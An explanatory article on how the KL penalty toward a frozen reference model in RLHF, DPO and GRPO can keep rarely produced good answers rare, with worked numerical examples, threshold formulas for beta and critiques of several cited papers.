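# Learning traps in preference optimisation: how a reference model can block the recovery of outcomes it makes rare

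## Preference training and the reference model

Preference optimisation is a stage in training language models. Developers collect comparisons between pairs of responses to the same prompt, then adjust the model to make responses like the preferred ones more probable. The two best-known methods are reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which usually uses the proximal policy optimisation (PPO) algorithm, and direct preference optimisation (DPO). Both keep the model being trained close to a second, frozen model, called the reference model.

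Staying close to the reference model can cause a problem when the reference model almost never produces some desirable response. The comparison with the reference can then hinder the updates that would make that response common. Cha and Cho (2025), in *Why Alignment Must Precede Distillation*, named this a "learning trap". Whether and when it happens depends on the objective that these methods optimise.

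### Comparisons and rewards

A language model writes a response one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time, and at each step it assigns a probability to every possible next token. The probability of the whole response is the product of the probabilities assigned to its tokens. In reinforcement learning, the model being trained is called a policy and written π_θ, where θ stands for its adjustable parameters.

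*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) describes the basic RLHF recipe as three steps. First, developers take a model trained to predict text from a large corpus and train it further on examples of good answers. This supervised fine-tuning (SFT) teaches the model the question-and-answer format. Next, they collect preferences and fit a reward model to them, a network that takes a prompt and a response and returns a single number. Finally, they generate responses with the policy (the model being trained), score them with the reward model, and update the policy to make high-scoring responses more likely.

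*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), OpenAI's paper on InstructGPT, used human judgements from about 40 contractors. The fine-tuning set had about 13,000 prompts and the reward-model set had 33,000. The contractors ranked between four and nine responses to each prompt, and each ranking gives several preference pairs, each with a preferred response and a rejected one. The contractors agreed with each other only about 73% of the time, so a model of their choices should allow for disagreement.

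The usual choice is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. It assumes that each response has a hidden reward R and that the chance of someone preferring A to B depends only on the difference:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(R(A) − R(B)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

Equal rewards give a probability of 50%, a gap of 1 gives 73%, and a gap of 2 gives 88%. Developers fit the reward model to make the recorded choices as probable as possible under this formula. The formula uses only the difference between rewards, so adding the same constant to every reward for a prompt doesn't change the probabilities.

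In this example, which uses made-up numbers, a model has only three possible responses to the prompt "How do I get red wine out of a wool jumper?" One recommends a hot wash, which will shrink the jumper. Another recommends cold water and blotting. The third adds diluted vinegar and a test on a hidden seam, and people like it best. The fine-tuned model gives the three responses probabilities of 0.70, 0.29 and 0.01, and their rewards are 0, 1 and 2. Under the Bradley-Terry model, 88% of people would choose the vinegar answer over the hot wash, although the fine-tuned model produces the hot wash seventy times as often.

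### The KL penalty and the shaped reward

With a reward model in hand, developers could simply train for the highest average reward. What they maximise instead is

E[R] − β·KL(π_θ ‖ π_ref).

Here E is the average over responses drawn from the policy. KL(π_θ ‖ π_ref), the reverse Kullback-Leibler divergence, is the average of log(π_θ/π_ref) over those same responses (logarithms are natural throughout). The coefficient β sets how tightly the penalty ties the policy to the reference. The reference π_ref is normally the fine-tuned model itself with its parameters frozen, and the policy starts as a second copy of it, so the penalty is zero at first and grows as the two drift apart. Freezing matters because a reference that moved along with the policy would register only the latest change and not the total distance travelled. (PPO also limits how far each update may go from the policy of a moment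 earlier, but that is a separate device.)

In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) used the penalty to keep the policy within the range of text where the reward model's scores are valid, and to keep the text coherent and on topic. In *Direct Preference Optimization*, Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) add that it preserves variety in the responses and stops the policy from collapsing onto a single high-reward answer.

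The penalty is an average over the policy's own responses, just as the reward term is, so the two fit under one average. The policy then maximises a shaped reward:

R − β·log(π_θ/π_ref).

PPO uses this quantity. A response receives a penalty if the policy makes it more probable than the reference model does, and a bonus if the policy makes it less probable. Suppose that partway through training, with β = 0.5, the policy assigns the three responses probabilities of 0.50, 0.40 and 0.10.

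| | Hot wash | Cold water | Vinegar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference probability | 0.70 | 0.29 | 0.01 |
| Reward | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Policy probability, partway | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.10 |
| log(π_θ/π_ref) | −0.34 | 0.32 | 2.30 |
| Shaped reward | 0.17 | 0.84 | 0.85 |
| Optimal policy | 0.21 | 0.63 | 0.16 |

The vinegar answer began with twice the reward of the cold water answer, but after its probability rose tenfold, their shaped rewards are about the same. Training still increases the vinegar answer's probability because both good answers are above this policy's average shaped reward of 0.50, but it has little room left to rise.

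How much room? The objective has an exact solution, which Rafailov and colleagues derive in a few lines. Define

π* = π_ref·exp(R/β) / Z,

where Z is whatever number makes the probabilities sum to 1. Substituting this into the objective turns it into β·log Z − β·KL(π_θ ‖ π*). The first term does not depend on the policy. The second is never positive and reaches zero only when π_θ equals π*, so π* is the best possible policy. In the example the factors exp(R/β) are 1, 7.4 and 54.6. Multiplying them by the reference probabilities and rescaling gives the last row of the table. At that point all three responses have the same shaped reward, 0.61, and there is nothing more to gain by shifting probability among them.

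The reward multiplies the reference probability rather than replacing it, so the vinegar answer becomes sixteen times as likely but remains less likely than the hot wash, which people like least. The outcome is very sensitive to β. The vinegar answer would get about 5% of the probability at β = 1 and about 64% at β = 0.25.

### From the optimum to the DPO loss

PPO has to approach this optimum by trial and error, generating responses and scoring them. That makes it an on-policy method, one that learns from what the current policy produces. Rafailov and colleagues noticed that the closed form allows a shortcut. Take logarithms of the formula for π* and solve for the reward:

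R = β·log(π*/π_ref) + β·log Z.

Z is impractical to compute for a real language model, because it is a sum over every possible response. It is the same for all responses to one prompt, though, and Bradley-Terry uses only the difference between two rewards, so Z cancels. What remains is easiest to read in terms of margins. The policy margin Δ_θ is the log-probability of the preferred response minus that of the rejected one under the policy, and the reference margin Δ_ref is the same difference under the reference. Replacing the unknown optimum π* with the policy in training gives

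P(preferred beats rejected) = σ(β(Δ_θ − Δ_ref)),

and fitting the policy to the recorded choices means minimising

−log σ(β(Δ_θ − Δ_ref)).

This is the DPO loss, which needs no separate reward model and no sampling during training. Developers can train on a fixed dataset of pairs, and training is off-policy whenever those pairs come from a source other than the current policy. Rafailov and colleagues used β = 0.1 by default and 0.5 for summarisation. The margin notation follows Yuan, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Mismatch within Reference-Based Preference Optimization*. This section corrects their description of β as the inverse of the penalty coefficient; in the derivation above, β is the coefficient itself.

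For the pair in which someone preferred the vinegar answer to the hot wash, the reference margin is log(0.01/0.70), or −4.25. A negative margin means that the reference model ranks the two answers in the wrong order. At the start of training, the policy margin equals the reference margin, so the loss is log 2, about 0.69. For the partway policy in the table, the policy margin is −1.61, an improvement of 2.64 over the reference. The loss has fallen to 0.24, even though the hot wash is still five times as probable as the better answer. If the recorded choices split 88 to 12, as Bradley-Terry predicts for these two rewards, the loss for the pair is lowest when the margin has improved by exactly 4, to −0.25, which is also the optimal policy's margin in the table.

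DPO thus depends on the reference model as much as PPO does, and it needs a suitable one, ideally the model that generated the preference pairs. When the model behind a public dataset is unavailable, Rafailov and colleagues first train a substitute reference on only the preferred responses, to bring it closer to the distribution of the data.

### GRPO, and the sum over tokens

*DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a variant of PPO. PPO trains an extra network to predict how much reward to expect, and uses the prediction to judge whether a response did better or worse than usual. GRPO drops that network. Instead, it draws a group of responses to each question (64 in the DeepSeekMath runs) and scores them all. It then subtracts the group's mean reward from each score and divides by the group's standard deviation, so a response counts as good if its reward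 is above the group's mean.

GRPO still ties the policy to a reference model. It subtracts the KL penalty in the training objective instead of in the reward, with a coefficient of 0.04 in those runs, and estimates the penalty from each sampled token as π_ref/π_θ − log(π_ref/π_θ) − 1. If each response in the example were a single token, this formula would give 1.40 for the vinegar answer, compared with 2.30 for the plain log-ratio. The average over the partway policy's responses is 0.19 either way. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *On the Design of KL-Regularized Policy Gradient Algorithms for LLM Reasoning*, point out that GRPO draws its samples from a slightly older copy of the policy and omits the weight that would correct for this, so its updates do not exactly follow the objective it is meant to optimise. This affects how accurately GRPO applies the penalty, but the penalty still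 compares the policy with the reference model.

Real responses contain many tokens, which affects the size of the penalty. The probability of a response is the product of its token probabilities, so its log-ratio is the sum of the token log-ratios. Suppose the policy makes each of 40 tokens just 10% more probable than the reference does. The response is then about 45 times as probable as under the reference, and its log-ratio is 3.8. A single token can also account for almost all of the sum. For example, the reference may be fluent about stain removal but very unlikely to write "vinegar" where the good answer needs it.

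PPO applies the penalty to each token, while the reward model scores the whole response. GRPO divides both the reward part and the penalty by the response's length, so each token counts for less in a long response than in a short one, but the balance between reward and penalty within a response stays the same.

### Modes, support and recall

In practice, "the vinegar answer" is a large family of similar strings of words. A mode is a region of similar outcomes where probability is concentrated. The reference model in the example has a large mode at the hot wash, a smaller one at cold water, and almost none at vinegar.

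Reverse KL gives a policy a small penalty for abandoning a mode of the reference and a large one for settling where the reference has little probability. A policy that put all its probability on the hot wash would have a divergence of log(1/0.70), or 0.36, from the reference. One that put it all on the vinegar answer would have a divergence of log(1/0.01), or 4.61. This is why reverse KL is called mode-seeking. Forward KL, KL(π_ref ‖ π_θ), averages over the reference's responses instead, and it grows without limit if the policy drops any response that the reference still produces.

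A model's support is the set of outcomes to which it gives nonzero probability. Rafailov and colleagues assume a reference model with full support when they prove that their reparameterised reward can represent any set of Bradley-Terry preferences. This assumption is harmless for language models, which give nearly every string some probability, however small. But because support then rules out almost no strings, it is a poor guide to what a model can be trained to do. Cha and Cho require desirable behaviour to lie within the reference model's support, but they concede that the probabilities of forgotten behaviours are rarely exactly zero.

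Recall, or coverage, is the more useful quantity. It describes how much of the range of wanted outcomes a model gives non-negligible probability. Cha and Cho measure it as the average log-probability that a model assigns to outcomes drawn from the true distribution, so values closer to zero are better. Suppose a good adviser would recommend cold water half the time and vinegar half the time. The reference's recall is then the average of log 0.29 and log 0.01, which is −2.92. Raising its vinegar probability to 0.10 at the expense of the hot wash improves recall to −1.77, while lowering it to 0.0001 reduces recall to −5.22. All three references have identical support. With the same rewards and β = 0.5, the optimal policy gives the vinegar answer a probability of 66% under the reference with the best recall, 16% under the original and 0.2% under the one with the worst.

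## What a learning trap is

A reference model with poor recall gives some good answers almost no probability. Cha and Cho argue that this holds back preference training in two ways, which they together call the low-recall trap. In the sampling trap, the policy starts as a copy of the reference, so it rarely produces those answers and on-policy training has few chances to reward them. In the learning trap, even when one of those answers turns up, the objective penalises the policy for making it much more common than the reference does.

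### The argument, step by step

The case for a learning trap has three premises and a conclusion:

1. The reference model makes a desirable outcome rare.
2. The training objective charges the policy for departing from the reference.
3. The charge for making the outcome common exceeds the gain in reward.
4. So the outcome stays rare after training.

Premise 1 is a fact about a particular reference model, and anyone who can read off the model's probabilities can check it.

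Premise 2 holds by construction for PPO with a KL penalty. It fits DPO less well because DPO has no separate penalty. If the reference model ranks a pair of answers wrongly, DPO's updates shrink before the policy learns the right ranking, which Yuan and colleagues call premature satisfaction. For DPO, premise 3 therefore has to become the claim that updates toward the better answer shrink too early.

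The argument depends mostly on premise 3, which holds for some amounts and not others. In the stain-removal example, the vinegar answer gets 2 more in reward than the hot wash but starts 4.25 behind it in log-probability. The penalty for closing that gap is 2.12 at β = 0.5, slightly more than the extra reward, but only 1.06 at β = 0.25. The vinegar answer therefore ends up just behind the hot wash in the first case and well ahead in the second. Cha and Cho support the premise by letting the reference probability go to zero, where the penalty grows without limit. In real reference models the probability stays above zero, so the premise has to be checked case by case.

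In Cha and Cho's experiments, models aligned after distillation end up with lower rewards. This result is mainly evidence for the conclusion. It is weaker evidence for premise 3, because a distilled model also samples the target less often.

### Four training runs

A thought experiment with four training runs separates the two traps. The runs differ in whether the data include vinegar answers and whether the KL penalty is on. All four use the earlier reference model with the worst recall, which gives the vinegar answer a probability of 0.0001, and the same rewards of 0, 1 and 2.

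| | Penalty on (β = 0.5) | Penalty off (β = 0) |
|---|---|---|
| Vinegar answers in the data | Settles at 0.2%: learning trap | Rises toward 100%: no trap |
| No vinegar answers in the data | Stays near 0.01%: sampling trap | Falls as cold water takes over: sampling trap |

Only the top-left run is a learning trap. The data contain the good answer, the reward favours it, and the policy could produce it, but the penalty stops it at 0.2%. Switching off the penalty while keeping the same data frees it. In the bottom row, switching off the penalty doesn't help, because no update ever rewards the vinegar answer. (In a real network all responses share parameters, so training on similar answers could still move it a little.)

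The bottom-left run would also hit a learning trap if a developer added vinegar answers to its data, because their probability would rise to 0.2% and stop there. Removing only the penalty wouldn't raise it at all. A developer who tried just one of these remedies could wrongly conclude that the remedy addressed the wrong problem.

The two traps also reinforce each other in on-policy training. If a method draws a group of 64 responses to each prompt, an answer with a probability of 0.0001 appears in about 0.6% of groups. Even at 0.2%, where the penalty holds it, the answer appears in only about one group in nine.

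### Other reasons a good answer can stay rare

The policy may be too small to represent the answer. A developer can check this by training the policy directly on copies of the answer, with no reference model in the objective. If the answer's probability still doesn't rise, the limit is capacity. Low capacity and low recall often occur together, since developers distil models to make them smaller.

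The reward may also fail to favour the answer. Suppose people liked the vinegar and cold water answers equally, so that both had a reward of 1. The reference made cold water 29 times as likely in the original example, and the optimal policy keeps that ratio at every positive β. A weaker penalty gets rid of the hot wash but doesn't make vinegar any more likely relative to cold water. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025) study the general problem in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*. The reward, the reference model, and the type and strength of the penalty together determine the distribution that training aims at. They find that, with a weak penalty and equal rewards, this distribution tends to be concentrated, whether the penalty uses reverse or forward KL. Their remedy changes the rewards and keeps the penalty.

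Finally, training can collapse onto one mode without any reference model. Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, consider a policy that chooses among a few outcomes and follows the exact gradient of its average reward. For two outcomes i and j, they show that

d/dt log(p_i/p_j) = p_i·a_i − p_j·a_j,

where p is an outcome's probability and a is its advantage, meaning its reward minus the policy's current average. Each outcome's push is multiplied by its own probability, so common outcomes get larger updates. With rewards of 0, 1 and 1 and the original starting probabilities, cold water at first gets 29 times the push that vinegar gets, although people like them equally.

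Sinha and colleagues' formula only partly supports their claim that collapse is inevitable even when rewards are equal. If every outcome had the same reward, every advantage would be zero and the exact gradient would not change the ratio; only random sampling would. The feedback occurs only when a worse outcome still has some probability, as the hot wash does here. To prevent collapse, Sinha and colleagues propose dividing each reward by the outcome's current probability, which would lead to an even split between the two good answers.

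The effect of removing the KL penalty helps distinguish this collapse from a learning trap. Removing it would worsen the collapse, which the penalty opposes, but it relieves a learning trap.

*Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR* reports both benefits and costs from the penalty.

The 2026 paper covers reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program checks each answer. Its experiments train a small Qwen model at six penalty strengths. On the PantryPlan task, the starting model already gave varied answers, with a diversity score of 0.91. After training, the score was 0.93 with the strongest penalty, β = 0.3, and 0.56 with a method that replays correct answers found earlier in training. On another task, MathIR, the model trained with the same penalty found at least one correct answer in eight attempts only 21% of the time, compared with 82% for replay.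 The MathIR result fits premise 3 but doesn't isolate it, because replay also changes the training data by adding correct answers.

### How distillation narrows a reference model

Knowledge distillation, a common way to make a model that needs less compute, trains a small "student" model on the outputs of a larger "teacher". The distilled model then often serves as the reference in preference training. Cha and Cho (2025) found in *Why Knowledge Distillation Works in Generative Models* that distillation can raise precision but lower recall. Precision is the average log-probability that the true distribution assigns to the model's outputs, while recall is the average log-probability that the model assigns to samples from the true distribution. A model with high precision and low recall produces plausible outputs from a narrow range.

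Cha and Cho's first experiment used points on a plane. The true distribution had eight separate clusters, each a Gaussian (a bell-shaped distribution around a centre), while the student had one Gaussian. When trained directly on the true data, the student spread over all eight clusters, with its centre in the empty space between them. To test distillation, Cha and Cho first fitted a teacher with four Gaussians, weighted 0.15, 0.26, 0.24 and 0.33. They then raised the weights to the power of 100 and rescaled them, so that nearly every sample came from the heaviest component, which covered the bottom three clusters. A student trained on those samples learned only that region. Its precision was better than that of the student trained on the true data (−0.70 against −20.26), but its recall was worse (−42.45 against −2.64).

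A power of 100 is extreme, but the language-model experiment is milder. Cha and Cho treated SmolLM2, an open model with 1.7 billion parameters, as the true distribution and sampled 10 million texts from it, each beginning with "The". They trained a 360-million-parameter teacher on these texts, then trained 135-million-parameter students on the teacher's outputs. They varied the teacher's sampling temperature. A temperature below 1 makes likely tokens even more likely.

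| Source of the student's training texts | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher at temperature 0.8 | −0.79 | −4.35 |
| Teacher at temperature 0.875 | −2.24 | −4.24 |
| Teacher at temperature 0.95 | −3.73 | −4.09 |
| Teacher at temperature 1.0 | −4.52 | −4.05 |
| The 1.7-billion-parameter model directly | −5.60 | −4.01 |

Distillation at temperature 1.0 reduced recall very little. Most of the loss came from lowering the temperature, so a distilled reference isn't necessarily a narrow one. The losses are much smaller than those in the Gaussian result, but numbers of this size for texts of up to 512 tokens only make sense as averages per token. On that reading, the 0.07 lost at temperature 0.95 adds up to about 7 over 100 tokens, which makes a typical text of that length more than a thousand times less probable.

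This gives premise 1 some support. But an average doesn't show which texts became rare, and a learning trap requires a particular desirable outcome to be among them. The same drop in recall could come from a small loss everywhere or a severe loss on a few kinds of text. Cha and Cho also tested only pretraining on generated text, leaving instruction tuning and preference training to future work.

### An earlier case in robot control

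Robotics researchers had already encountered the problem of a reference policy that was too narrow. In *On Pathologies in KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning from Expert Demonstrations* (2022, first presented at NeurIPS in 2021), Rudner, Lu and colleagues studied simulated robots that learn by trial and error with a KL penalty. The reference is a neural network fitted to an expert's demonstrations. In each situation it outputs a Gaussian over actions, with a mean (the predicted action) and a variance (the uncertainty).

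The reference's variance collapsed toward zero in situations that the expert never visited, where it should have been large. The reference therefore put almost all its probability near actions that no data supported, and almost none on any other action, however good. The KL penalty contains the term (μ − μ₀)²/(2σ₀²), where μ and μ₀ are the means of the policy and the reference and σ₀² is the reference's variance. If the means differ by 0.5, the term is 12.5 at a variance of 0.01 and 125 at a variance of 0.001. The gradient grows in the same proportion, so it pulls the policy strongly toward the reference's mean action, even if that action is bad.

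To test this, Rudner and colleagues kept the reference's mean fixed, at a quality of 60% of the best performance, and set its variance to 0.01, 0.005 or 0.001. As the variance shrank, the penalty and the gradients exploded, and the robots learned slowly or not at all. Even smaller variances caused numerical overflow.

In a harder task, a simulated five-fingered hand had to unlatch and open a door, with a reward only for success. All the references had the same mean, which by itself opened the door about 80% of the time, and differed only in how they estimated variance. With variances from neural networks, the trained policies reached at most 20% success and later got worse. With variances from a Gaussian process, a statistical model whose uncertainty grows away from its data, they reached nearly 100%. The neural-network references already had a minimum variance of about 0.01, but this didn't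 solve the problem. The reference also needs to be less certain in unfamiliar situations than in familiar ones.

Only the variance changed, so this is good evidence that a narrow reference can block learning even when the reward is right and the policy is capable of the task. It doesn't cleanly separate the learning trap from the sampling trap, because the robots gather their own experience and a policy pulled toward bad guesses tries fewer good actions. The numbers also don't apply directly to language models. A penalty term of 125 on one action corresponds to a token probability of about 10⁻⁵⁴, far below what a language model would ordinarily assign to a sensible word, although many smaller penalties can add up to a large one over a long response.

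## When the KL penalty in PPO outweighs the reward

PPO maximises the shaped reward, R − β·log(π_θ/π_ref). Let y* stand for a desirable outcome that the reference model makes rare. Cha and Cho argue for a learning trap in PPO by letting the reference probability of y* shrink toward zero:

as π_ref(y*) → 0, −β·log(π_θ(y*)/π_ref(y*)) → −∞.

The reward is finite, so the shaped reward of y* also falls without limit, however much people like the answer. Cha and Cho conclude that the penalty outweighs any reward and confines the policy to what the reference model already does.

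The limit is correct, but it assumes that the policy's probability of y* stays fixed while the reference's probability falls. In ordinary training, the policy starts as a copy of the reference, so the KL penalty on y* is initially zero, however small its reference probability is.

### How the penalty grows during training

Suppose the reference gives y* a probability of one in a million and gives nearly all the rest to one common outcome. The reward is 1 for y* and 0 for the common outcome, and β is 0.1. The KL penalty then depends on how much probability the policy gives y*.

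| Policy probability of y* | Penalty on y* | Shaped reward of y* | Shaped reward of the common outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.000001 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| 0.0001 | 0.46 | 0.54 | 0.00 |
| 0.01 | 0.92 | 0.08 | 0.00 |
| 0.022 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 0.1 | 1.15 | −0.15 | 0.01 |
| 0.5 | 1.31 | −0.31 | 0.07 |

PPO makes an outcome more probable when its shaped reward is above the policy's average. Here, that is true of y* until its probability reaches about 2.2%, above which the updates reduce it. The penalty therefore limits how far y* can recover but doesn't stop the recovery from starting.

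A little calculus gives the general rule for two outcomes. Let p be the policy's probability of y*, and let ΔR be the reward of y* minus the reward of the common outcome. The slope of the objective, as the log-odds of y* change, is

p(1 − p)·[ΔR − β·(rise in log-odds since the start)].

The bracket starts at ΔR and reaches zero once the log-odds have risen by ΔR/β. The reference probability doesn't appear in it. At β = 0.1 and ΔR = 1, the log-odds can rise by 10, which multiplies the odds by about 22,000 for any y*, however rare. A rarer outcome gets the same multiplication from a lower starting point. (The factor p(1 − p) is tiny at first because the policy almost never draws y*, which is the sampling trap.)

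Cha and Cho's limit describes a policy that doesn't start at the reference. If developers took the policy from one model and the reference from a much narrower one, y* could incur a large penalty from the first update. In the robot experiments of Rudner and colleagues, the penalties exploded instead because of the shrinking variance of a Gaussian reference.

### The threshold for β

The optimal policy is π_ref·exp(R/β)/Z. Dividing its value for y* by its value for a common outcome y removes Z and leaves

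π*(y*)/π*(y) = [π_ref(y*)/π_ref(y)]·exp(ΔR/β).

GX-Chen and colleagues build most of their analysis on this formula. The odds after training are the reference odds multiplied by exp(ΔR/β), so y* ends up more probable than y only if

β < ΔR / log(π_ref(y)/π_ref(y*)).

For the one-in-a-million outcome with ΔR = 1, the logarithm is 13.8 and the threshold is 0.072. For a one-in-a-trillion outcome with the same ΔR, the logarithm doubles and the threshold halves to 0.036.

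| β | Odds of y* if the reference gives it one in a million | Odds of y* if the reference gives it one in a trillion |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.022 to 1 | 0.00000002 to 1 |
| 0.05 | 485 to 1 | 0.0005 to 1 |
| 0.03 | 300 million to 1 | 300 to 1 |

Making y* a million times rarer only halves the threshold, but the probability of y* changes abruptly around it. For the one-in-a-million outcome, lowering β from 0.087 to 0.062 raises that probability from about 9% to about 91%, so two developers with similar settings could see opposite results.

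GX-Chen and colleagues describe 0.001 as a commonly used value of β. At that value, with ΔR = 1, the penalty would keep y* less likely than the common outcome only if the reference odds against y* were worse than about 10⁴³⁴ to 1. Cha and Cho therefore overstate the problem when they say that the penalty can overwhelm the preference signal "for any practical value of β" even when the reference probability is above zero.

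Only the ratio ΔR/β enters the formula, so a value of β is hard to interpret without the scale of the rewards. If people prefer y* only slightly and the reward gap is 0.1, the thresholds above fall to 0.0072 and 0.0036. Cha and Cho's Gaussian experiments use rewards of up to 10, which raises the thresholds.

GX-Chen and colleagues checked the threshold in a small simulation with 100 possible outcomes. One good region had a reward of 0.75 and a log-probability of −4.05 under the reference. Another had a reward of 1.0 and a log-probability of −5.95. According to the formula, the preference should switch at β = 0.25/1.90, or 0.132. The trained policy preferred the region more likely under the reference at β = 0.15 and the higher-reward region at β = 0.10. The simulation isolates the penalty's effect because the policy started with equal probability on all 100 outcomes, so it sampled both regions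 from the beginning.

When there are more than two outcomes, a decent answer may do more than a bad one to keep the best answer rare. In the stain-removal example, the reference model with the worst recall gives the hot wash a probability of 0.71, cold water 0.29 and vinegar 0.0001. Under the optimal policy, vinegar becomes more likely than the hot wash once β is below 0.226, but more likely than cold water only below 0.125, because its reward advantage over cold water is half as large. At β = 0.2, the policy recommends cold water 94% of the time and vinegar 5% of the time. It rarely recommends the hot wash, so a developer who checked only for bad answers would think training had succeeded.

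The formula should also use the total probabilities of whole families of responses, because any particular long answer is extremely improbable, even the ones a model gives most readily. A developer who measured a single string could easily mistake an ordinary answer for a lost one. If all the vinegar answers have one reward and all the cold water answers another, the formula holds for the two families' total probabilities.

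### A reference probability of exactly zero

If π_ref(y*) is exactly zero, the optimal policy gives y* zero probability at every positive β, whatever the reward. Any policy that gave y* even a one-in-a-billion probability would have an infinite KL divergence from the reference.

*RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) treats the reference as a prior, a distribution over responses held before any evidence comes in. The evidence is the assumption that the model's responses are optimal, and exp(R/β) measures how well each response fits it. Multiplying the prior by this measure and rescaling gives the posterior, which is the same π* as before. Training then moves the policy towards that posterior. The odds formula is Bayes' rule, with ΔR/β as the strength of the evidence for y* over y. Strong enough evidence can overcome any positive prior,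 however small, but a prior of zero stays at zero.

In *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training*, Balasubramanian and Kasiviswanathan (2026) reach a matching result for OAPL, a recent training method whose target also multiplies a frozen reference by an exponential of the reward. Such a target can preserve or reweight the reference's modes but cannot add new ones.

A language model gives an outcome a probability of exactly zero only if a developer bans a token or cuts off the unlikely ones. For the usual case, where every probability is positive, *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) proves that the optimal policy gives every action some probability, and concludes that a KL penalty prevents mode collapse. The proof is sound, but this guarantee does little to protect a rare answer. At β = 0.1, the one-in-a-trillion outcome ends training with a probability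 of about two in a hundred million, which is still too low to be useful.

The Bayesian reading also suggests that a learning trap may not always be a fault. If the reference gives an answer low probability because the answer is incoherent, a high reward probably reflects an error in the reward model, and the penalty should hold the answer down. But if the reference is a small distilled model, it may have lost the vinegar answer for lack of capacity. Its low probability is then no evidence about whether vinegar works, yet the penalty applies in the same way.

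### Equal rewards

When two outcomes have equal rewards, ΔR is zero, so the formula leaves the reference odds unchanged, as in the earlier case where people liked cold water and vinegar equally. The threshold for β also drops to zero. GX-Chen and colleagues (ICLR 2026) show this in a simulation where the reference made one correct answer fifteen times as probable as another, and the ratio was the same after training.

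When a program checks the answers, correct ones normally get equal rewards, with 1 for every correct answer and 0 for every wrong one. Suppose a reference gives 90% to wrong answers, almost 10% to a familiar correct method and one in a million to an unusual correct method. At β = 0.05, the wrong answers almost disappear. The familiar method rises to nearly 100% and the unusual one to one in a hundred thousand, a tenfold gain for each. Reducing β further towards 0 changes almost nothing. At β = 0, the objective has the same value however probability is split between the two correct methods, so which one survives depends on random sampling and the details of the algorithm.

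This is a mild learning trap. The penalty discourages any shift toward the unusual method, and no difference in reward encourages one, so even a tiny penalty is enough to prevent it.

### Forward KL

Researchers often recommend forward KL for preserving variety. GX-Chen and colleagues derive the optimal policy when it replaces reverse KL in the penalty:

π*(y) = β·π_ref(y)/(Λ − R(y)),

where Λ is a constant, larger than the highest reward, that makes the probabilities sum to 1.

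For the one-in-a-million outcome with ΔR = 1 and β = 0.1, this formula gives the common outcome about 10% and y* about 90%. The result is almost the same for the one-in-a-trillion outcome. Under reverse KL, y* got 2.2% in the first case and almost nothing in the second. Forward KL penalises the policy for dropping what the reference produces but has no separate penalty for adding something new. GX-Chen and colleagues show that the optimum can place probability where the reference has none, if the reward there is higher than anywhere in the reference's support. Cha and Cho note in a footnote that forward KL relaxes the support barrier, but that developers rarely use it at scale because it is unstable and has high variance.

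Forward KL doesn't help when two outcomes have the same reward R. Their probabilities under the optimal policy have the same denominator, so the policy keeps their reference odds, as it does under reverse KL.

*Beyond Mode Collapse* seems to contradict GX-Chen and colleagues because the two papers use forward KL for different purposes. *Beyond Mode Collapse* attributes the collapse of GRPO to reverse KL and proposes an approximation to forward KL, which it uses to fit the policy to a new target distribution built from the responses sampled in each group. GX-Chen and colleagues analyse forward KL as a penalty toward the reference. Changing only the direction of that penalty leaves the reference's bias among equally good answers in place, whereas a new target can remove it.

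The penalty may also act differently in GRPO, which GX-Chen and colleagues note may be following forward KL by accident. *DeepSeekMath* estimates the KL for each token as π_ref/π_θ − log(π_ref/π_θ) − 1. Differentiating this estimator on tokens drawn from the current policy gives the penalty a weight of β·(1 − π_ref/π_θ) in the update, which can never exceed β. If a token has a probability of one in a million under the reference model and one half under the current policy, then at β = 0.04 the weight is at most 0.04, compared with a PPO penalty of 0.52.

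Cha and Cho expect the PPO mechanism to occur in GRPO too, because they assume GRPO keeps a reverse-KL penalty or an equivalent. This conclusion doesn't follow for versions of GRPO that use this estimator. If a rare answer with a clearly higher reward stays rare under such a version, the sampling trap is the more likely cause.

### Rescaling the rewards

GX-Chen and colleagues propose to fix the equal-reward problem by changing the rewards. Their method, mode anchored reward augmentation (MARA), works on each batch of sampled responses:

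1. Choose a reward threshold above which a response counts as good.
2. Among the good responses in the batch, find the one that the reference makes most probable. This is the anchor, z.
3. Replace the reward of every good response y with R(z) + β·log(π_ref(z)/π_ref(y)).
4. Leave the other rewards alone and train as usual.

The new reward gives a good response y a bonus for being rare under the reference model. Subtracting the usual KL penalty gives a shaped reward of R(z) − β·log(π_θ(y)/π_ref(z)), where z is the anchor response. The reference probability of y cancels out, leaving only that of z, so all good responses have the same probability under the optimal policy.

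In the stain-removal example with the worst reference and β = 0.5, the vinegar answer normally ends up at 0.2%. If the threshold is 1, cold water becomes the anchor and the reward for vinegar rises from 2 to about 5. The optimal policy then gives cold water and vinegar 43% each and the hot wash 14%. Vinegar is no longer rare, but the policy doesn't favour it over cold water, although people do. If the threshold is 2, vinegar is the only good answer and serves as its own anchor, so nothing changes. MARA therefore depends on a common answer that is nearly as good as the rare one.

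MARA also weakens the KL penalty's protection. A nonsensical string that the reward model wrongly scores above the threshold would earn a bonus for being improbable. MARA adjusts only responses that the policy has already sampled.

GX-Chen and colleagues tested MARA on three tasks. In the simplest, a Qwen model with 3 billion parameters had to pick 1 or 2 at random and received a reward of 1 for either number in the right format. Across several values of β, all but one of the runs without MARA ended up giving a single answer, usually 1, which the starting model already favoured. With MARA, many runs gave the two numbers about equally often and still used the right format. The runs without MARA collapsed further than the odds formula predicts, unless the starting model almost never chose 2. The formula describes only the optimum, and some of the collapse probably came from the training process,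 through the kind of feedback Sinha and colleagues describe.

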